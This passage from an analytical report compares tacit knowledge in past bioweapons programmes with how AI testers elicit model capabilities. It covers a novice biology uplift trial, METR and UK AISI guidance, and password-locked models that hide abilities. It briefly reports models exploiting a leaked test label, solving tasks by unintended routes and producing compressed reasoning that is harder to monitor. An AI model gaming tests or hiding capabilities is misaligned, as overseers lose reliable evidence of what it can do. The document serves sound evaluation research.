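| South Africa | Limited | Free of interference, but its director used it for personal gain | None able to cause mass casualties, though death squads used its assassination weapons |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Limited | Secret, and disrupted by a move to avoid discovery | None that worked |

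Besides keeping people apart, secrecy damaged covert programmes by leading them to choose staff for loyalty over ability, and to abandon or move work whenever discovery seemed likely. The effect on skill is easiest to see where a team broke up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that a team working on a common project develops communal knowledge that no single member fully has, and that this knowledge tends to disappear when the members separate. Stephen Turner would presumably deny that the group itself knows anything, but on either account a government that disperses a team should expect to lose some of the team's ability, even if it still employs every member.

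Organisation affects the people who assess weapons as well as those who build them. Kathleen Vogel, a biological chemist who moved into the social study of science, examined both in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). Her cases include Stepnogorsk, two experiments in synthetic biology and the Central Intelligence Agency's assessments of Iraq, and she interviewed intelligence analysts and policymakers. The book traces the effects of expertise, secrecy and writing style inside the agency, according to New Books Network's summary. In the best-known failure, the agency's technical analysts believed an informant code-named Curveball, who claimed to be a chemical engineer. Patel (2013), reporting on a talk Vogel gave about the book, writes that these analysts worked separately from colleagues who could have told them he was really a taxi driver.

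### Missing skill or bad management

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases mix two explanations, lack of expertise and bad management, because bad managers drive out skilled people and also waste the skills of those who stay. Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime soon replaced its professional scientists with loyal members of the ruling party. By the end, the programme lacked expertise because of how politicians had run it.

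Jacques Hymans, one of the four reviewers, asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as the book claims. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow, whereas Iraq's few scientists had nowhere to hide from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that progress came from individual directors and politicians who overcame the system. She adds that South Africa's programme had ample freedom and achieved little. That case shows that freedom isn't enough, but her appeal to exceptional directors makes the theory harder to test, since anyone can explain away a success in a badly run programme by crediting an unusually good director.

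How often the programmes failed also depends on what counts as success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk. Hymans points out that this happened years before the Soviet military had the weapon it wanted, and that the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that an agent is not a weapon until its makers can also deliver it reliably and cause mass casualties. That definition is sensible for a military programme, but less reassuring about a group that would settle for something cruder, which might need less skill and organisation than any of the states did.

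Aum Shinrikyo allows a better comparison, because the same leaders ran a chemical programme and a biological one, and only the chemical one led to successful attacks. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton studied both programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), drawing on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Presenting the study, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that a trained chemist could follow a recipe, but that biology was different: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." The quotation is from *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report carried by CNAS, the think tank that published the study.

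The chemical and biological programmes had the same leaders, so bad leadership alone can't explain why the chemical one did so much better. Danzig's explanation fits the difference, but he was speaking of people who are "appropriately trained", and the cult may simply have recruited better chemists than biologists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also attributes some of the biological failure to tacit knowledge lost after the cult moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. A move disrupts equipment and living material too, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from lost knowledge.

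Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. The Glasgow physicists who measured sapphire also kept going through months of poor results, but they had a Russian colleague who could tell them what to change, and the cult had no such adviser. Without informed correction, persistence may produce only more failures, and an AI tester who reruns a weak prompt a thousand times could be in the same position.

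The rarity of biological attacks is poor evidence that the skill is scarce, though it is sometimes offered as further proof. A shortage of willing attackers would keep attacks rare even if the skill were common. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and almost none of these people want to hurt anyone.

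### Whether kits and services lower the skill needed

Since at least the 1980s people have predicted that new technology would remove the need for expertise in biology. Vogel calls this the "deskilling" claim, and in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013) she traces its influence on American policy. In a 2009 strategy, the White House expected the barriers of expertise and cost to keep falling until many adversaries could obtain a potent biological weapon. Supporters of the deskilling claim pointed to automated equipment, commercial suppliers of DNA, and students doing work that had once needed a specialist.

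Vogel contrasts this "biotech revolution" model with a slower "biotech evolution" model. The second model is based on case studies of commercial biotechnology, some of which followed a technology for 20 or 30 years. In the few cases that succeeded, an innovation typically took 35 years to mature. Even well-funded companies that had no need for secrecy struggled to make new techniques work.

Vogel's most telling example is a 2002 experiment in which virologists in New York made poliovirus from synthetic DNA with materials anyone in the field could buy. The researchers had to prepare one ingredient themselves, and were delayed until they learned to judge, by sight and other senses, when it was ready. Commentators worried that terrorists could follow the published article, but Vogel reports that people without this sense have failed to repeat the experiment even with the protocols and free access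 to the materials. She doesn't say how many tried or for how long, so it is unclear whether they needed to work with the original team or only to practise.

In 2008 the J. Craig Venter Institute published the synthesis of a complete bacterial genome. Ten researchers had worked on it for several years with help from three gene-synthesis companies. Vogel rightly cites the project as evidence that advanced work still demands specialised know-how and teamwork, but it also shows that a buyer can obtain part of the necessary skill as a service. The companies needed skilled staff, but the institute's researchers did not have to do that part of the work themselves. Whether a service lowers the barrier for a particular group therefore depends on which steps it covers and whether the company will sell to that group.

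Several British-based scholars agree with Vogel. According to Eden and colleagues, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argued in a 2014 article that policymakers neglect tacit knowledge, and so misjudge the threat from biotechnology and design poor policies against it. In the same year Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris described common beliefs about synthetic biology and security as "myths". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that exaggerating how easy the work is can itself do harm. She quotes the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, who said that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept repeating how simple such weapons were to make.

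The sceptics have good grounds for saying that making one step easier does not make the whole project easy, but their use of old programmes to predict what new tools can do is less convincing. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, observes that the Soviet programme had so many other problems that its failure with genetic engineering is a bad test of the technique. PCR machines did eventually replace technicians with exceptional manual skill, and nobody can tell from Soviet history which of today's difficult steps will also be automated.

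### Brent and McKelvey on AI models

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments have put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, which they take to show that a determined person can do difficult technical work without an apprenticeship. They also draw on past efforts to document how researchers make viruses. From these cases they derive a list of what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that language models can put these elements into words.

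For their other evidence, they asked three models released in 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the answers accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly expects models to "substitute for previously tacit knowledge" when they help people with laboratory procedures.

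Both sides use poliovirus as an example. Vogel says that people with the written protocol failed because they lacked a trained eye, and Brent and McKelvey say that a model can supply accurate guidance for the same kind of work. Both could be right, because a model can give better instructions than a journal article, explain a term and suggest what to check when something goes wrong. In Collins's terms, this could make up for a lack of much relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as skill from hands-on experience that people cannot easily put into words. Much of what historians have called tacit does not meet that definition, so part of the disagreement is over what the word means.

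The bomb-maker's success is weaker evidence than it appears, because he worked in chemistry, where Danzig thinks trained people can follow recipes, and because an unknown number of others tried and gave up. The conversations are limited as evidence because Brent and McKelvey knew enough to recognise an accurate answer, and no novice tried to carry one out. In reply to the general argument, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that AI instructions sometimes contain critical errors that a beginner can't detect, and that even perfect instructions give the reader no practice and no way to adjust for local conditions.

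Her reply is plausible for a user who asks once and follows the answer. It is less plausible for someone who works with a model for weeks, reporting each failure and trying again, because some of that exchange resembles an apprentice learning from a teacher. Tests that ask a model written questions can't settle which picture is more accurate. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concern that the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work makes it harder to test AI in biology rigorously.

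### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received training only in safety and some general techniques for using AI models. They were given goals without methods, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

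The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the web. Staff scored the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus.

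Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the web group (6.6%) managed this. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial can rule out a very large benefit from AI but not a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Given the success rate in the web group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Even a doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

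The AI group did better on less demanding measures. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the full sample but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

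Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On the central estimate, if 20 out of 100 novices would complete a task using the web, about 28 would complete it using the web and AI. The interval also includes no benefit and some harm. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, but it uses far more of the data.

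### Hands, screens and the skill of asking

The participants' difficulties did not closely match what the theory of tacit knowledge would predict. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which biologists usually learn from a mentor. The researchers had expected novices to find it hard, but more than half of the web group succeeded. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for that task. These were errors in explicit knowledge, and even someone with excellent manual skills would have failed by following the advice.

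Five people also completed the central tasks without an AI model or a teacher. Both groups named YouTube, which Collins's laser builders didn't have, as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show a learner how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like, but it can't correct her mistakes. If recorded demonstrations convey a good part of the skill, learners have an alternative to reading a document or visiting a laboratory.

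Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that do well on biology tests helped so little here. The tests may leave out what makes laboratory work hard, or the novices may have failed to get the models' best help. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could have examined photographs of their work. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use without more skill was apparently not enough. Failing to get a model's best help is under-elicitation by the user, so the trial measured what beginners got out of these models rather than the most anyone could have got.

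The trial can't establish whether an expert in elicitation could have obtained the right DNA sequences from the same models. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that it tested only models from mid-2025, and they warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Companies have released much stronger models since, and users have had more time to learn how to work with them.

The trial was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, which might welcome a finding that AI gives novices little help. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and the researchers consulted it about the design, but it had no authority over how they ran the study. Registration and blind scoring also left little room for influence over the main result. A more important limitation is that the trial made everything except the bench work easier than it would be in reality. Participants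 had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find materials, keep their work secret or combine the tasks into one project.

The novices also worked alone, with email and messaging blocked, so the trial can't show what AI would do for a team. The weapons programmes provide evidence about large organisations, but from long before these models existed. In those programmes, how the work was organised largely determined whether one group's skill reached the next. The poliovirus experiment and the novices' preference for video suggest that hand skill is the hardest part to convey reliably in text. AI testers hardly need hand skill, but they do need colleagues who can tell them what went wrong. A testing body that splits its staff into teams and forbids them to discuss their methods, perhaps to honour confidentiality agreements with different developers, could repeat the Soviet mistake.

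## What testers say and write about how they elicit capabilities

AI testers work with text and code instead of cells or metal, so they ought to learn more from a written guide than the staff at Stepnogorsk learned from protocols. Testing bodies have published several guides. METR (2024) issued detailed guidelines for eliciting capabilities from agents, and in 2025 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described the protocol its own researchers follow. Much of this guidance is clear, but some steps depend on the tester's judgement, and the guides don't explain how to exercise it.

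### One agent test, step by step

The following example and its numbers are fictional, but most of its steps come from METR's guidelines. An outside tester wants to know whether a new model, working as an agent, can fix faulty software without help.

She first decides that the ability would matter if the agent could finish repairs that take an experienced engineer a day. Gekker and colleagues advise that experts should easily agree on whether a result crosses such a threshold, and should have any arguments about the threshold before the test. She then writes 30 tasks. She puts 20 in a development set, on which she can try out improvements as often as she likes, and keeps the other 10 for the final measurement.

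Next she writes instructions to go with every task. METR recommends including a few generally useful facts, such as the date, how the tools work and what language models tend to be good and bad at. She leaves out hints about particular tasks, because METR considers a model's need for them a real limitation. If she were studying the danger from an inexperienced user, her prompts should resemble what such a user would write. UK AISI, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, suggests taking prompts from recordings of such users working with a model.

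The tester then sets the number of attempts and the computing budget. Barnes, METR's founder, gave two figures when commenting on a method she had helped draft for Anthropic's safety policy. A task counts as passed if the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the tester should spend about $1,000 on computing for each task. Anyone can copy both figures, but the tester needs to run enough attempts to tell whether the model meets the 10% threshold. A model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

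METR also wants a scaffold that, at a minimum, lets the agent reason in writing before it acts (chain-of-thought), use a command line, and manage tasks too long for the model to read at once. METR supplies some basic agents but expects developers to have significantly better ones.

On its first pass through the development set, the agent repairs 3 of the 20 programs. The tester reads the transcripts, which record everything the agent wrote and did. In six of the failures, the agent stopped to wait for approval, but nobody was there to give it. In four, a bug in her scaffold cut off the end of the instructions. In the other seven, the agent misunderstood how the program worked.

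METR would call the waiting and the bug "spurious" failures, because they don't reflect the model's ability and have easy fixes that would help on nearly any task. The tester may remove the cause, patch the run by hand or count it as a success. The seven misunderstandings look like "real" failures, which have no "obvious fix". She should make a "good-faith best effort" to reduce them on the development set, then leave alone any that occur in the final measurement. When she tells the agent to check its work, it checks so thoroughly that it runs out of budget on long tasks. Telling it to hurry would help with those tasks but harm its work on others, a problem METR calls a "tradeoff".

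She revises the prompt and scaffold until the agent repairs 12 of the 20. METR also recommends at least basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions and uses its tools well. The tester can't do this because she can only send requests to the model, so her result may be too low by an amount she can't estimate.

METR's stopping rule lets her finish once she has dealt with every spurious failure and all the major types of failure. She can also stop after addressing the five most important causes if new ones keep replacing them. She runs the final ten tasks, and the agent completes four. METR regards a much higher score on the development set as a possible sign that a tester has fitted her set-up to those tasks. The agent scored 60% on the development set and 40% on the final tasks, but with only ten final tasks, two more successes would have closed the gap. Finally, she writes down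 the cause of each failure so that someone else can check her classifications, and declares that she knows of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

### Sorting the steps

The table sorts these steps by Collins's kinds of knowledge, leaving out the somatic kind, which hardly matters here. The last column is an interpretation.

| Step | What a newcomer can copy | What may stay unspoken | Nearest kind |
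|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Task files, published threat models | What level of ability experts would call dangerous | Explicit, partly collective |
| Writing prompts | The prompts themselves | Wordings that testers keep secret, or tried and dropped | Explicit, partly relational (concealed) |
| Setting attempts and budget | The numbers | Defaults that nobody thought to report | Explicit, partly relational (mismatched salience) |
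| Building the scaffold | Source code | Better scaffolds that developers keep to themselves | Explicit, partly relational (concealed) |
| Reading transcripts | Transcripts and search software | What strikes an experienced reader as odd | Relational, perhaps collective |
| Diagnosing failures | Lists of failure types | Whether an unfamiliar failure has an easy fix | Strong candidate for judgement |
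| Revising and fine-tuning | Code and training examples | Which change to try first | Mostly relational |
| Stopping | A rule or a deadline | Whether more effort would pay off | Strong candidate for judgement |

Testers can get even the explicit steps wrong. On May 28, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's safety tests. Six days later it corrected one setting from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (a token is a word or part of a word). Anyone who had copied the original setting would have given the model a smaller token budget than Anthropic did. OpenAI made a larger correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Nineteen days after publication, it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The staff at these companies presumably knew their own software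 better than any outsider, so inside experience doesn't prevent such mistakes.

Unreported defaults are harder for a reader to correct. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers, looked at studies of models whose extended reasoning can be turned on or off. Only 21.2% of the full papers and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed which setting the researchers had used. A researcher who left the setting at its default may not have thought of it as a choice, which would make this a case of mismatched salience. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item reporting checklist. If readers can repeat the work from papers that follow it, the missing knowledge was relational.

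Testers may also withhold a method deliberately. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities in *Singapore Consensus* after a conference of more than 100 people. They expect that a company or country might want to warn others about a dangerous ability it had found, but note that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". OpenAI's reporting on Astra is consistent with this. For one hacking test, the company lists the materials the agent received, the five attempts it had and the 16 achievements that earned credit. Its general account of elicitation mentions "scaffolding and prompting where relevant" but doesn't describe the scaffolds or the prompts. The reason for the omission could be secrecy, commercial rivalry or a belief that few readers would care.

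### Reading transcripts

Testers can find problems in transcripts that they would miss from the score alone. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model received five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. The transcripts showed that some interim versions of the model had worked it out from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". OpenAI has decided to retire the test, partly for this reason.

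Once someone has found such a leak, anybody can write a check for similar labels. A rule for noticing the first leak is harder to write, because the reader has to find it odd that the model knew how many answers to look for. On the same test, Astra scored 0%, while its predecessor had scored 7.6%. Refusals probably don't explain the drop, since a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse also scored 0%. The two scores don't show whether the newer model was worse at the task or had trouble with the set-up, but an experienced reader of transcripts might be able to tell.

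People can't do all of this reading themselves. UK AISI reports in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) that it generates thousands of transcripts. It has built Inspect Scout, an open-source program for analysing them, with the company Meridian Labs. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, has advised on the program's features. Developers also use software for this. Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached answers to a web-research test by unintended routes. After Anthropic blocked those routes and reran the problems, the model still solved eight, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

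These tools turn part of the skill into a black box of the kind Collins described. Someone still has to decide what the program should look for, and a program that searches for known faults may make its user too confident that there are no others.

### Whose failure is it?

METR's guidelines make some diagnosis look easy to teach. They give three signs that a failure comes from a model's bad habits rather than a lack of ability, and a newcomer could start applying them on her first day. The first is that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot the failure and correct it. The second is that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, could learn to recognise examples of the failure accurately. The third is that the failure recurs in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard tasks are.

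METR also gives a rule for some borderline cases, such as when a browsing tool fails to display part of a web page. The failure looks like a bug, but METR tells testers to treat it as the agent's own underperformance if a repair would help only with that page, because such a repair could fit the set-up too closely to one task. Colleagues might once have passed this judgement on to each other, but METR now sets it out in two sentences.

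Testers can agree on a diagnosis, such as refusal, and still record it differently. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work that people usually learn from experience or from contacts in the field. Astra scored 63.33%, below the experts' 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get a cautious upper estimate, and the score rose to 90%. If each question counted once, Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got six wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its calculations, which would make the score 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Both methods put the model above the experts, but in a closer case one could put it above them and the other below. How to score refusals is a convention that testers can write down and follow without long experience.

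Real failures are harder to classify because METR defines them by the absence of an obvious fix, and what is obvious depends partly on what the tester has seen before. METR accepts that such a failure may come from a scaffold that isn't sophisticated enough, if a better one would take a lot of work to create or identify. In the fictional test, seven failures looked real to a tester who could think of nothing that would help. A colleague who had seen the same misunderstanding in another model might know that it disappears when the agent can run the program one line at a time, and she would then fix it and report a higher score.

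### Knowing when to stop

METR's stopping rule has a similar problem. The tester may stop after addressing the top five causes of failure, but how soon she gets to five depends on how finely she divides them. For example, she could count "misunderstands the program" as one cause or split it into four.

Her closing declaration is an even weaker safeguard. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The less a tester knows about elicitation, the more easily she can declare this in good faith. METR acknowledges that it is hard to be sure, since another team might try 100 strategies and find one within a week that produces large gains. It doesn't require evaluators to rule this out. Ideally, it says, a second team would try to beat the result, and someone would later compare the model's actual performance with the evaluators'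 predictions. These checks are much better evidence than the declaration because they don't depend on what the first team knew.

A deadline may determine when testers stop. In 2024, UK AISI described three levels of testing. The lightest consists of automated tests that take a few days. The second adds elicitation that testers work out by hand for the model, and takes one to two weeks. The third includes extensive work by outside experts and can take several weeks. Testers move to the next level when a result is worrying or surprising.

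This saves effort, but it means testers decide whether more elicitation is worthwhile when they have done the least. If a light test misses an ability, its result won't be surprising, and testers may never run the more thorough test. UK AISI raised this possibility itself, and treated how far lighter tests can stand in for thorough ones as an open scientific question. It also left open how much effort to spend tailoring elicitation to each model.

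### Unfinished guides

Phrases such as "good-faith best effort" could mean that the skill can't be fully written down, or just that METR hadn't finished writing the guidelines. METR called the collection that includes them a "beta" and an "early working draft", and numbered it version 0.1. In one footnote it describes an explanation as "very incomplete", and in another it promises a specific number after a full trial of the procedure on a reference model. Gaps like these are poor evidence for tacit knowledge, because METR knew what information was missing and intended to find it.

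"Good-faith best effort" is different, since no trial run would produce a number to replace it. Someone could still make it more precise by specifying hours of work, a computing budget and a list of methods to try. In one sentence of her remarks on Anthropic's policy, Barnes gives exact figures for the success rate and the budget but asks only for "good scaffolding". She could presumably have named a particular scaffold, but a better one might have appeared within a few months, and testers would then have had a reason to use the worse one. A vague word can be the better choice in a guide that has to outlast several models. This reasoning is close to the economists' explanation of tacit knowledge.

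UK AISI's protocol has gaps of both kinds. Its written part covers experimental design, such as choosing a baseline and running a pilot study, and gives practical advice on detecting "egregious failures" and exhausting the prompt techniques that might help. Researchers there also report negative results, which scientific papers usually leave out, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. For the more intuitive parts, UK AISI has a working group instead of a rule. Its staff may have tried to write a rule and failed, or they may not have had time, since the protocol was two months' work.

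*NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network's guidance published by Singapore AISI, came two years after METR's draft and still left scaffold design to other documents, including METR's example protocol (2024). If the missing parts were merely unfinished, they have been slow to appear. But there may also be little demand for a fuller public guide, because few people do this work and many of them can ask one another.

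METR acknowledged when it published the guidelines that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them, or confirmed by experiment that its types of failure behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". If the types do not predict which failures more work can fix, a tester who confidently sorts failures by type has a habit rather than a skill. Thornton's objection to Collins, that tacit knowledge must also be knowledge, is fairly strong here.

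### What testers gain by saying it is hard

Testers' accounts of their own work generally support the idea that it takes judgement. In an interview on AXRP (episode 34, 2024), Barnes said that a benchmark is usually just a set of questions and answers, while METR's evaluations are more like a protocol, in which people have to remove spurious failures on development tasks and then look out for warning signs in the real test. A protocol depends more than a benchmark does on the people who carry it out, and Barnes runs an organisation of such people, so she had reason to stress the difference. Her description also closely matches METR's published guidelines, so it adds little independent evidence.

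*The Benchmark Ceiling* calls good evaluators scarce, but it is discussing the related job of writing test questions. It argues that less expert writers produce mostly easy and medium questions, which can't distinguish between the best models. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that people who write good questions are also good at elicitation. For example, a virologist might write an excellent question and have no idea why an agent keeps failing to open a file.

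UK AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much as a well-motivated attacker might. This admission is more persuasive than a boast because it reflects badly on the institute's own results, although it also helps justify a larger budget.

Testers more often show modesty by calling a result a lower bound. OpenAI does this for Astra, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its own results, which come from a single simple scaffold, as a "conservative lower bound". According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats its published time horizons the same way. The phrase is usually accurate, since someone else might find a better method. It also protects testers, because the later discovery of a hidden ability can't prove them wrong. But it doesn't indicate whether the true figure is slightly higher or several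 times as high, and it is sometimes incorrect. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score on one hacking test may be inflated because the model could have encountered the flaws during training, in which case the score could overstate its ability to attack unfamiliar software.

Developers' own admissions suggest that working inside a company is not enough to elicit a model's capabilities well. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* notes that Anthropic considered its model "under-elicited" on a test of whether it could choose the best moments for harmful actions, badly enough to weaken confidence in the result. Anthropic's staff had full access to the model and colleagues who had trained it. They could see that their elicitation had fallen short, which is a useful skill in itself, but they had no better result.

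Job notices are a different kind of evidence, because an employer who misdescribes a job gets the wrong applicants. A notice METR used in 2024 lists experience at a leading AI developer as a bonus, alongside others such as knowledge of cybercrime and skill at hiring. METR evidently thought the experience useful but would hire people without it. It might have liked to require more, but a non-profit can't insist on a background that few applicants have. By 2025, METR wanted researchers who would "rapidly execute experiments" on how elicitation techniques affect results. A tester who has time to run such experiments can choose a technique without having a feel for which will work.

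### How fast the skill goes out of date

MacKenzie and Spinardi worried that weapons designers would retire and take their skill with them while the weapons stayed the same. Testers who elicit AI capabilities can lose part of their skill while still in their jobs, because the models change. This ageing of skill needs a different remedy from uninvention. A laboratory that fears uninvention should keep good records and train successors, but even a perfect record of how to elicit a model from 2024 may be of little use to someone testing one from 2026.

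Researchers could directly measure how an elicitation technique ages by applying it to successive models and recording how much it adds to each one's score, but the evidence so far is less direct. They would need tasks that even the newest model often fails. Otherwise the gain would shrink because the model was already near the maximum score, and a good technique would look obsolete.

The clearest example is chain-of-thought. In 2024, METR told testers to make sure that an agent could reason in writing before acting. OpenAI now trains its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, so testers no longer have to arrange it. The old advice therefore seems redundant for these models, although further prompting about how to reason may still help.

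Something similar may be happening to scaffolds. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of software for coding agents, cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that reached about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It suggests that the first few components, such as a command line and a way to edit files, improve results a lot, and that later ones mostly improve safety and convenience. If so, experience in building elaborate scaffolds is worth less than it seems. But the study offers this as a hypothesis, compares scaffolds rather than generations of models, and says the minimum needed will probably vary by task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also notes that scaffolds tailored to a task can still change a model's measured ability substantially.

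Some techniques lose value, but testers also have new things to learn. *Frontier Lag* observes that researchers writing in early 2023 had no reasoning setting to report, but by May 2026 leading models had one, along with tools and other options. New techniques can also make a tester's knowledge of an old model incomplete. UK AISI noted in 2024 that outsiders may discover ways to elicit new capabilities after a model's release, and suggested testing again when they do.

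Skill at reading transcripts, which looked relatively durable, may also be becoming less useful. When UK AISI tested Astra before its release, it found that the model reasoned in a more compressed style than its predecessors and more often used unclear phrases, though testers could still generally follow the reasoning. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries that ordinary users see in place of the full reasoning were missing. UK AISI thought some of the unclear phrases would make sense to a reader with the right context, such as those referring to the levels OpenAI uses to classify cyber requests. A developer's employee might recognise such a phrase at once, while an outsider who had read transcripts for years could miss it. A short glossary would remove much of this insider advantage.

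Knowledge of how to elicit capabilities goes out of date, which also weakens the case for hiring former developer staff for what they learned there. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) job notice promised applicants that they would be "amongst the first to interact with new models before anyone else". Early access is mainly an attraction for recruits, but regular contact with new models may also keep testers' skills current. Someone who left a developer two years ago could know less about eliciting today's models than an outsider who tested one last month.

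## Elicitation experiments in which the model's ability is known

Job histories and written guides suggest who ought to be good at elicitation, but they don't show how often a tester misses an ability that a model has. Her ordinary test results don't show this either, because a low score may reflect a weak model or a weak tester. This is the experimenter's regress again, since we can't tell which is weak without knowing how good the tester is, and the obvious way to learn that is to check whether she finds the abilities that models really have.

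### How much a negative result is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that the test never reports an ability the model lacks. If a team finds the ability with probability s when it is present, the chance that the model has it even though the team found nothing is

0.3(1 − s) / [0.3(1 − s) + 0.7]

Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability. A team that finds a present ability nine times in ten would miss 30 of these and rightly find nothing in the other 700. When this team finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is therefore about 4% (30 of 730). For a team that finds a present ability half the time, which would miss 150, the chance would be about 18% (150 of 850).

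Both teams could report that they tried hard and the model failed, but a developer willing to accept a 5% risk should release the model after the first team's report and not after the second's. If another team with a 50% success rate also finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 18% to about 10%, but only if that team's mistakes are independent of the second team's. If those two teams use the same published methods and miss the same models, the chance stays at 18%.

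The value of a negative result depends on s. Researchers can't measure s on ordinary models because they don't know which ones have the ability. They can measure it on models with planted limits, which hide an ability that the researchers know is there. Weber's critics did something similar when they fed known pulses into their gravitational-wave detectors.

### What recovered a locked ability

This work began with the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built in 2024. A model's score with the password was the ceiling, which the researchers then tried to reach without the password. They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and explaining mistakes in code.

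Fine-tuning on correct worked examples brought performance close to the model's known ability on every task except explaining mistakes. When the answers were long, training on 512 examples was not much better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on examples from one school subject often unlocked other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

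The method did less well when the examples were poor or hard to imitate. The model stayed well below its ceiling at explaining mistakes, probably because the reference explanations were unlike the ones it had learned to give. When the researchers used examples from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a real evaluation in which Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by training it on answers from an earlier Claude.

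They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. A tester can use this if she can recognise a good answer but can't write one. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model so rarely gave a correct answer that there was little to reward. The researchers could not easily get PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to work, though another team might have. They give this only one sentence, so a reader can't tell whether PPO was unsuitable or they hadn't found the right settings.

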